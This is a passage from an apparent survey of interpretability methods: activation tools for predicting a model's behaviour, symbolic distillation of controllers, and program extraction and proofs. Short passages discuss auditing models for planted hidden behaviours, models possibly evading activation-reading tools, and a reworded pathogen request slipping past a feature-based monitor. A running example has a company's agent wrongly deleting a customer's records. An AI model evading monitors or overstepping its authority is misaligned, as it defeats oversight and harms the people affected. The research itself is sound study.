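A second agent, the predictor, then received a transcript and a claim and had to estimate the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. It could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

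The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
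| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. To try to overturn this result, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second target, Qwen3-8B, and varied how often the predictor could use a tool and how many positions it could read. For short transcripts, they supplied the descriptions of every token. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. None of this produced any uplift.

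With each tool, the predictor reversed between 8 and 16% of its verdicts, usually towards "this edit won't matter". With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case, plausible descriptions led the predictor to misjudge a true claim. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and replacing it there stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant, although it had answered correctly from the transcript alone.

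The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link for 3 of them (0.6%). Reading every token of the transcript raised this only to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of the claims where the edit made no difference, and they gave the predictor almost no information that wasn't already in the transcript.

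Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend these tools for generating hypotheses, and experiments could then choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested whether models could guess the explanations without the tools. They took four puzzles that natural language autoencoders had helped to explain, including the planned rhyme and the ignored calculator result, and described only the behaviour to two Claude models that predate the method. The published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts at every puzzle. Four puzzles are a small sample, and people who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions. Still, if a capable model can guess the likely causes of Anna's deletion from the transcript, the phone company's difficulty is telling which guess is right.

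### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours leave unusually obvious traces. In some games the target model hides a secret word, and an investigator can win by looking for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt. The cause of the randomNum mistake was in the prompt, so a tool that reported "parameter names" would only have repeated what the predictor could already see.

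Several results support this explanation. Minder and others found that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compares a model's weights before and after such training and finds that the behavioural change is concentrated in a few directions. Keeping only the strongest direction isolates the planted behaviour. AuditBench comes closest to a direct test, because it varies the training while keeping the behaviours and the investigator the same. Activation tools helped on one of its four kinds of target and hurt on two, which shows that training can determine whether the tools help. But all four kinds had planted behaviours, so the benchmark can't show how well the tools work on behaviours that weren't planted. Models might also learn to evade tools that read their activations.

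The ban on interventions could also explain some of the difference. Steering with edited descriptions sometimes changed Claude's rhymes, so a tool that can intervene may reveal causes that a read-only tool misses. Karvonen and colleagues could not test this without revealing their answer key. AuditBench did allow steering, but its mixed results show that allowing interventions does not guarantee uplift. Steering based on successful attempts to extract confessions was among the best activation tools, while steering towards honesty was the worst.

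A more discouraging possibility is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done under different conditions. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues provided evidence against the strongest version of this idea. They gave two models moral dilemmas, with or without a remark from the user that the author of the story was probably in the wrong. The remark made both models' verdicts less accurate, yet a search of 500 responses from each found that one model mentioned it at least 4 times and the other 113 times.

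Im and colleagues then kept the text of a response fixed and replaced activations at the question and at "filler" tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, with those from the run under the other condition. This closed 16% of the gap between the two runs' next-word predictions in one model and 19% in the other, which was 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as swapping the same number of random positions. Those activations therefore carried part of the remark's unspoken influence.

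This is consistent with the null result, because Im and colleagues had activations from both runs, whereas the predictor had to work out from one run what the other would look like. Their work suggests a reason why natural language autoencoders might miss causes. They trained a small network to turn one run's activations into the other's. It reproduced the other run's behaviour much better when trained to match that run's output than when trained to match its activations. In one model, training on activations closed 20% of the gap in predictions, and training on outputs closed 48%. A natural language autoencoder also learns by matching activations, so it may omit details that matter to behaviour.

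Another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that a model has special insight into its own reactions. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own answers, and trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and when the roles were reversed, Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. Other researchers found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models, but on a narrower task involving planted hints.

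The two designs also differ in their task. In auditing games, the investigator looks for what is wrong with a model in general, while in CHIVE it judges whether one detail of a prompt mattered. A tool could be good for the first task and useless for the second. Repeating one kind of task on both planted and natural behaviour, with the same tools, would separate the effect of planting from the effect of the task.

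CHIVE's question is the relevant one in Anna's case, and an investigator can answer it with reruns. An investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model, but 10 to 15 edits with 30 answers each also require 300 to 450 extra answers. That is practical after a complaint but not before every action. Karvonen and colleagues see their test as a stand-in for questions that reruns can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. They consider failure on checkable questions a bad sign for these harder ones.

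### A software agent on live websites

The prompts in CHIVE's main test were mostly short conversations, but an agent that works for an hour builds up a long history, and each action changes what it sees next. In November 2026, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied one such agent in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* The agent used live websites and was built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards. At every step it received a list of the actions available on the page, but in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions it chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that the page did not have.

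A linear probe could often predict this before the agent had written a word of its reply, scoring 0.80 on the same scale as in the table above. Steering activations along a similar probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. At those rates, 1,000 actions would contain 96 invented ones instead of 326, and about half of the 96 would be new errors caused by the steering. "Corrected" also means only that the action exists on the page, so it may still be the wrong thing to do.

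The probe did not explain why the agent invented actions, and its direction depended on formatting. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the JSON data format, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. A safeguard like this could therefore fail if a routine software update changed the formatting.

They searched for a responsible circuit, but the best combination of changes to attention heads and multilayer perceptrons fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions. This suggests that the computation is spread over many components. A ready-made sparse autoencoder yielded no interpretable features that explained the choice.

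The part of the input responsible for the agent's choice also varied. The action list clearly mattered, but scrambling it changed a valid choice only when the agent had no other source for that choice. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element earlier and could recover it from its history. This is the study's most direct evidence that causes extend over several steps. Aghzal and colleagues support the broader claim, that failures build up gradually over a long run, mostly by arguing from how agents work.

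Counterfactual tests become harder to interpret in such runs. When the researchers removed the valid action that the agent had chosen, it invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step. The phone company would face the same problem if it removed Anna's email. Its agent might then open other records in a different order, so the company could no longer match the two runs' activations step by step. The company could instead keep the original history, delete only the email and rerun the final step. But if the agent had already written "customer wants line closed" in its notes, the history would still contain her request.

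## Replacing a controller with a tree, formula or program

Aghzal and colleagues could not find a circuit that explained their web agent's invented actions. Another approach is to leave the network's internals alone and build a second system that makes the same choices but that people can read. This *symbolic approximation* can be a decision tree, a formula, a set of rules or a program. Most of this work concerns *controllers*, systems that repeatedly choose an action, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, based on the current situation.

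An operator can keep the network in control and treat the approximation as an explanation of it, or replace the network with the approximation. The evidence is considerably better for the second use.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, and ends in an action. Every question and every final action is a node. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method for fitting a tree to a network's choices:

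1. **Run and record.** The network controls the system for several runs. VIPER records every state it reaches and the action it chooses there.
2. **Weight.** For each state, VIPER takes the future reward expected if the network acts as usual and subtracts the reward expected after the worst possible action. The difference is the state's weight.
3. **Fit.** VIPER draws a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and a standard algorithm fits a tree to it.
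4. **Repeat.** The new tree takes control. VIPER records the states that the tree reaches, labels them with the actions the network would have chosen, adds them to the data and returns to step 2. After the last round it keeps the best tree.

Suppose a car on an empty straight road can expect 100 points if it holds its course and 98 if it takes the worst action. At the edge of a cliff, the best action still gives 100 points, but the worst gives 0. The weights are the differences, 2 and 100, so if both situations are equally common, the cliff appears 50 times as often in the training set. Training therefore concentrates the tree's questions on the decisions where a bad action loses the most points.

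| Task | Tree size | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Play Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Make a simulated robot run | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first two scores are the maximum possible. For Pong, an earlier method called DAgger, which repeats the same loop without weights, needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score.

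Trees are also easier to check mathematically. On a simplified Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games, but a proof tool found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The original network did not have this flaw, although it may have had others. The proof applies only to the tree, so it could not have revealed the network's weaknesses.

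### Programs and formulas

A program can do things a plain tree cannot, such as adding up past sensor readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. A person first writes a "sketch" that limits the programs' form. The search then makes small changes to a program and keeps the version whose actions are closest to a trained network's.

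One program it found controls the accelerator using two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale, and otherwise for 0.40. It then computes the accelerator setting as

3.97 · current gap + 0.01 · sum of recent gaps + 48.79 · latest change in engine speed (earlier reading minus newer one)

where the gap is the target speed minus the actual speed. Engineers have used controllers of this kind for decades, so many of them could read and adjust this one.

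The programs were slower than the network. They took 61.6 seconds to complete a lap on an easy track, compared with the network's 54.3, and 158.9 seconds on a harder one, compared with 109.7. But they finished laps on four tracks not used in training, while the network crashed on all four.

Slow driving explains much of why the programs seemed to generalise better. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a reward that put less value on speed. Only 4 of 15 networks learned the harder track, but all 4 then finished both of its test tracks. On the easier track, 13 of 30 learned to finish, and about 70 to 75% of those finished each new track.

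Rajabpour and colleagues also built a task in which a program does seem to have a real advantage, finding a path through a large, mostly empty maze. A language model wrote a standard search algorithm that worked on mazes of any size, whereas the networks mostly failed even on small ones. The researchers call this a proof of concept, partly because the algorithm assumes the agent can jump between distant positions.

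*Symbolic regression* searches for a short formula. It usually starts with random formulas, keeps those that best match the network's outputs, and changes and recombines them over many generations. It penalises complexity to keep the formulas short. PySR, a common program, measures complexity by counting symbols, so 3 × x + a has a complexity of five, as *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) explains. In newer work, a neural network helps write the formula. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), for example, uses transformers to find formulas for the controllers of simulated creatures.

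Formulas can also have memory. *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) evolved formulas with internal variables that change over time. These formulas performed comparably to neural networks on various control tasks.

However, a good average can hide rare failures. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, derived formulas for swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. After some tuning, the formulas earned about as much reward on average as the networks. But with the formulas, the system behaved badly for a long time from more starting positions, and in some cases the researchers proved that the bad behavior would never end. They found more such cases with simpler controllers.

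### Three recent replacements

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, June 2026) replaced a neural network controller with a decision tree of 199 nodes. The controller reroutes electricity through a simulated 14-substation grid, choosing among 219 switching actions to relieve overloaded lines. The tree was fitted to the network's choices in stressed situations, where at least one line was above 85% of its limit.

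The tree earned 23% more reward than the network it imitated. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes picked poor actions at random, while the tree always chose the same action in the same state. A better-trained network might have outperformed the tree. In one episode, the tree briefly loaded a line above 120% of its limit.

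The tree works much less well as an explanation of the network. The two chose the same action in only 78.3% of test states. When the researchers scrambled different inputs to see which ones mattered, they found that the network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on how the substations were wired. This test can mislead when inputs are correlated, but it suggests that the two often reached the same decision for different reasons. An engineer who read the tree to learn why the network chose an action could therefore get the wrong answer even when the tree and the network agreed.

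In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) achieved much closer agreement for teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for targets on a grid. With five drones, trees of about 1,800 questions each matched the networks on 97.9% of test states. Allowing about 4,200 questions raised agreement only to 98.3%.

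In the third example, *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) designed a network that they could turn into logical rules without fitting a separate tree. Its first layer works roughly like "and", its second like "or", and training pushes its values towards true or false. After training, they removed unnecessary connections, rounded the remaining weights to 6 or −6 and read off the rules.

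In one task an agent has to pass through three doors in a corridor. Of 32 trained networks, 26 solved it, and 25 of those could be converted into rules that solved it in the fewest possible steps. Baugh and colleagues also changed the task so that the agent had to operate the goal instead of walking onto it. They rewrote the rules by hand and converted them back into a network, which solved the changed task without retraining. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed the changed one.

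The rounding can change decisions, as it did in the one conversion that failed. Three conditions counted towards an action, with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. When only the condition with the smallest weight was true, the action's score was about −1.3 and the network did not choose it. Rounding made all three weights equal to 6, which raised the score to 6, and the rules recommended two actions at once. In simplified blackjack, converting the network lowered its win rate from 42.2% to 40.8%.

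### How small errors add up

*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, an approximation gives the same output as the network. For a controller with a fixed list of actions, it is

fidelity = test states where both choose the same action / all test states

If a replacement agrees with the controller on each decision with the same independent probability f, the chance that they agree on all of n decisions is fⁿ. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. With 99.99% fidelity, the chance of an hour without a disagreement is 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 3%.

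| Fidelity | Expected disagreements per hour | Chance of an hour with none |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 36 | practically zero |
| 99.99% | 3.6 | 3% |
| 99.999% | 0.36 | 70% |
| 99.9999% | 0.036 | 96% |

Fidelity this high is also hard to demonstrate. If a test on n independent states finds no disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Establishing 99.999% fidelity would therefore take about 300,000 states with no disagreements. Farooq and Iqbal tested 20,000 states, a large number for this kind of work, and found disagreements in about 2% of them.

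In practice, disagreements between the controller and its replacement tend to come in runs, because successive states resemble each other. Compared with independent disagreements at the same average fidelity, this means more hours without any disagreement but longer stretches of wrong decisions in the remaining hours.

Some disagreements with the network also matter more than others. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which one controller differs from the network in a single state and gets no reward, while another differs almost everywhere and gets nearly the full reward. High fidelity can also be easy when one action dominates. In the power grid tree, one branch near the top covers 89.6% of the samples and assigns them all the same switching action.

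For the drones, Farooq and Iqbal proved a worst-case bound on the chance of a bad event:

chance with the network ≤ chance with the tree + number of steps · error rate

With 200 steps and an error rate of 2.1%, the last term alone is 4.2, so the bound is useless here because no probability can exceed 1. They therefore also simulated the original networks and found collisions in 0.2% of runs, compared with a calculated 0.3% for the trees. The two rates were close partly because only 7% of the disagreements happened when drones were near each other. This result is reassuring for these drones, but it was observed in one simulated task and does not guarantee safety.

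### Errors that lead to new situations

The calculation so far assumes that the approximation faces the same situations as the network. But a tree that steers slightly wrong moves the car to a part of the road where the network never drove. If the training data contain only the network's own driving, the tree was trained on no examples of how to get back, so it is likely to make another, larger error.

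Errors do much more damage when the tree can't recover from them. Suppose a run has T steps, each correct step earns one point, and the tree has a small probability e of making an error at each step. If it recovers immediately, it loses about e·T points. If one error ruins the rest of the run, that error loses about T/2 points on average, so the expected loss is roughly e·T²/2. For 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the tree loses about 0.2 points in the first case and 20 in the second.

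This is why VIPER lets the tree take control and records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, so that the tree can learn to recover. When Verma and colleagues ran their search without this step, it found no program within the twelve-hour limit that could finish a lap. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) also found that including this step worked better than simply copying the network on standard control tasks and simulated robots.

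Bastani and colleagues prove that, for a close variant of VIPER, the loss grows at most linearly with the length of the run if the approximation is accurate in the critical states. The proof doesn't strictly cover decision trees, because the usual way of fitting them lacks a property that the proof requires.

Retraining also depends on a simulator that produces the relevant situations. Farooq and Iqbal started their drones at random positions and warn that their results don't cover other starts, such as drones bunched together. An unattended system will eventually meet a situation that nobody simulated, where both the network and its replacement are untested.

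### Readable to whom?

A tree with 1,800 questions is hardly easier to understand than a network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's deeper trees because a person can't work through their computations by hand. But a person can follow one decision without reading the whole tree. The drones' trees are at most 15 questions deep, so each decision depends on at most 15 answers. That could be enough for an investigator explaining one accident, but not for a regulator who wants to know what the controller might do in general.

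Kohler and colleagues turned this distinction into a way of scoring readability without human raters. They rewrite every controller as plain Python in which each operation appears separately, and then measure two things:

- the time it takes to compute one action, which stands for the effort of following a single decision
- the size of the program in bytes, which stands for the effort of reading all of it.

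The rewriting matters because, without it, controllers of very different sizes got almost the same scores.

They applied this to about 40,000 controllers. Trees did better than small neural networks on the first measure, but on the second, a neural network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of controller offered the best balance of reward and readability on every task. A small neural network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best at Pong. None of their small controllers could solve Seaquest, a video game described by 180 numbers.

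The scores make it easy to compare thousands of controllers, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses a similar benchmark to judge how far it can prune decision trees. But the scores don't account for meaning. Replacing the variable name "x7" with "line_loading" makes a program longer, and therefore worse by the second measure, although most engineers would find it clearer. Finding out whether people can use formal rules requires experiments with people.

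### Inputs without a vocabulary

Most of these successes depend on inputs that already have names. VIPER's Pong tree received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, while the network it copied took the screen image as input. For the drones, Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 candidate quantities by hand, including the distance to the nearest target. When they gave the trees only the raw observations, fidelity fell from 97.9% to 78.2%.

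A rule about the raw pixels of a camera image, such as whether pixel 40,317 is brighter than 0.6, is readable but meaningless. Researchers usually add a neural network that detects objects and then write rules about the objects, as *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does for video games. But the detector is itself a neural network that needs explaining. If a car fails to brake because the detector missed a pedestrian, the rule "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" is clear but doesn't explain the failure.

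Baugh and colleagues had their network learn its own terms from a 3-by-3 grid of observations, then looked for a definition of each one. This worked for their corridor, where one term meant that a closed door was one step ahead. But the grid is very small, and nobody has shown that the method works for street scenes.

Text is no easier to handle. A tree for the phone company's agent would need yes-or-no facts such as "the customer asked for deletion". But Anna and the company disagree about whether "please close my old line" is such a request, and another language model would probably have to decide.

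A program is also harder to find when the controller has many possible actions. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the search grows explosively when a controller has to set many values at once, as in a mobile phone network. Its method searches for a separate program for each value and adds a module that enforces the constraints between them. An agent that can write any email or run any command has far more possible actions than a network controller.

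### Deploying the readable model itself

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case would make that model unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the reader may not know which.

The power grid tree, for example, is wrong about the network in more than a fifth of the test states. But if the tree itself runs the grid, the tests in its branches are exactly the reasons for its actions, and only its performance matters. Developers can also train a tree without a network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly on the task, so there is no second model for it to differ from.

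The examples here only partly support the usual objection that readable models perform worse. Performance did not drop in Pong, but the running robot earned 4% less reward and laps on the harder racetrack took 45% longer, while the grid tree improved performance. Rudin's argument is therefore convincing for controllers with a modest number of meaningful inputs, where developers should at least try a readable model before they settle for a network. It is much less convincing for driving by camera or answering emails, because no readable model comes close to doing these jobs.

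Readability also doesn't make a controller safe. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) replaced a network that balances a pendulum with a shallow tree that performed equally well, but the tree switched rapidly between extreme forces where the network had pushed smoothly, which could wear out a real motor. People and proof tools do have a better chance of finding such faults in a readable controller before anyone switches it on.

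An operator could also run both the controller and its replacement, and stop whenever they disagree. At 99.99% fidelity and ten decisions a second, a driverless car would have to pull over three or four times an hour, often unnecessarily. At the same fidelity, a grid controller that acts every five minutes around the clock would stop about once a month.

The phone company can follow Rudin's advice for part of its agent. A language model could still read the emails, while a short program used database fields to decide whether to delete a customer's records, and refused whenever the customer had another line in use. That program would have kept Anna's records however the model interpreted her email, and its log would have recorded the true reason. But it would have protected her only because someone had thought of customers with two lines when writing it.

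## Extracting algorithms and proofs from networks

A decision tree can make the same choices as a network for different reasons, as the power grid tree often did. Other researchers try to recover the network's own procedure from its weights and activations and write it out as code. Related work uses a description of the procedure to prove a theorem about the network. A proof would suit an unattended system because it covers untested inputs and nobody has to read it when the system acts. But so far these methods have worked only on small networks and on single layers of larger ones.

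### A program from a recurrent network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced a method called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, as their memory. MIPS has four steps:

1. **Train.** It searches for the smallest network that does the task without any errors on test data.
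2. **Simplify.** Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. MIPS switches to a simpler equivalent set and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Discretise.** It collects the hidden states from many inputs and looks for a regular pattern. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS replaces them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. Other hidden states form clusters that stand for combinations of bits.
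4. **Search for code.** The network has now become a lookup table, which gives the next state and the output for every state and input. MIPS looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. One bit was the output and the other was the carry. The extracted program outputs 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the carry are 1, and carries 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1, it starts with the lowest digits:

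| Digits of 3 and 1 | Carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from the bottom up, is 100, which is binary for 4. Michaud and colleagues used the proof tool Dafny to verify that the program correctly adds any binary numbers, including ones outside the test set. As with the Pong tree, the proof covers the program and not the network it came from.

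MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures happened during extraction. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries into the lookup table, so no exact formula fitted it, although a person might still have seen the pattern. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities, which caused MIPS to fail on tasks such as reporting the most frequent number so far.

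### Programs from transformers

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer designed for program extraction. Every intermediate result is a single number, each attention head learns to copy one earlier number, and each arithmetic unit usually combines two. When the task is to tell whether the last two bits differ, the extracted program simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right. The method also handles continuous quantities such as moving averages. It solved most of the tasks perfectly but reached only 2% accuracy on one about motion in a magnetic field.

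Knowing a network's task is not enough to know its algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues removed a network's arithmetic units, the network found the larger of two numbers by copying that number instead of calculating it.

Ordinary transformers are harder to translate. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate the network literally into a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this gives a program of 16,201,616 lines. They then remove everything that has little effect on the output, which leaves three lines that count how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent.

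Huang and colleagues extracted short programs only for tasks where a network could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. They trained on inputs shorter than 50 characters and tested on inputs of up to 150. Among algorithmic tasks, extraction worked for all eight where a network handled the longer inputs and for none of the three where it didn't. Among tasks that involved recognising patterns in strings, it worked for 9 of 14 and none of 3, respectively. A network that relies on many separate shortcuts may have no short program to find. An operator could treat a failed extraction as a warning, but it would have been a false alarm for 5 of the 22 networks that handled the longer inputs.

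Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of inputs. That threshold is far too low for an agent that deletes records. They also doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, though parts of one might be.

### Training networks to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training so that each neuron would have few connections to trace. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code, and for 20 simple tasks their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

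One circuit, with nine connections, chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

A different circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and correctly predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about a new kind of input is much better evidence for an explanation than a small circuit alone.

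Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever reach the frontier. Larger sparse models were both more capable and more readable, but the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one, to translate activations between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's choice, but a second attempt on another task had a weaker effect.

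Later work has also used small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. In their five-layer model of children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each multilayer perceptron can be active at once. After the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95% of the original probability of "eat". Removing those 11 still left 20% of it, so other neurons could partly support the same prediction.

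Because the true neurons in this model are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also test how well a sparse autoencoder recovers them. They compared each neuron's output direction with the closest direction in the autoencoder's dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. A *transcoder*, which is trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71.

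### Grading an explanation with a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how networks work to prove guarantees about their performance. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. When the input is 7, 40, 41 and 12, about 77% of a network's attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest goes to 40.

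A proof in this framework is a calculation on the weights that gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The explanation allows the calculation to skip cases, but for anything the explanation doesn't cover, the calculation has to use the worst case. A good explanation therefore gives a high bound with little computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

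| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: tries all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A crude limit on one nearly irrelevant path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

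The networks in every row are equally accurate, but the guarantee collapses in the last row because of a path that contributes almost nothing to the output. A proof that uses little compute cannot show that this path is harmless, so it has to allow for the path making nearly every answer wrong.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the limit on the error grows from one layer to the next:

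limit after this layer = K · limit before it + error added by this layer

Here K is the most the layer can magnify a difference between two activations. If K is 3 in every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to 590 after ten layers, even if the layers add no further errors. In a real network, errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can rely on this only if it shows why they must. Gross and colleagues suspect that this often can't be shown briefly.

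Researchers have made some progress beyond the simplest networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) presents a formal proof for a multilayer perceptron that does clock arithmetic. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a meaningful bound for a single multilayer perceptron in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, but not for the full model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can deviate from the layer it describes when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. In one of their examples, rewording a sentence about cultivating a pathogen made the most active features describe workplace culture, and an automatic monitor reading those features would have let the request through. Special training lowered the proven error bound by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2,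 but they could still guarantee the survival of only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features under such changes. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed 21% of the time when one word was replaced with a synonym. Their verifier handles only one layer at a time.

### Verifying a controller

For controllers, engineers usually want a guarantee about which states the whole system can reach. *Formal verification* of this kind needs a written specification of the possible starting states and the states the system must reach or avoid. It also needs a model of the environment, usually equations for how the system responds to each action.

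Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, give a small example with two quantities, x₁ and x₂. Both start between 0.7 and 0.9, and the controller has to bring them into a target region near zero. It does so by setting a, the rate at which x₂ changes. For positive values of x₁ and x₂, their trained controller computes

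a = −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂

A verifier follows all the starting points at once. Over the whole starting region, a lies between −3.76 and −2.99. Suppose the controller holds the value of a fixed for 0.1 units of time. Adding the lowest change in x₂ to its lowest starting value, and the highest change to its highest starting value, gives a new range of 0.32 to 0.60. The true range is 0.36 to 0.56, because the lowest a never occurs with the lowest x₂. If the verifier starts the next step from the wider range, the overestimate can keep growing until the range is too wide to prove anything.

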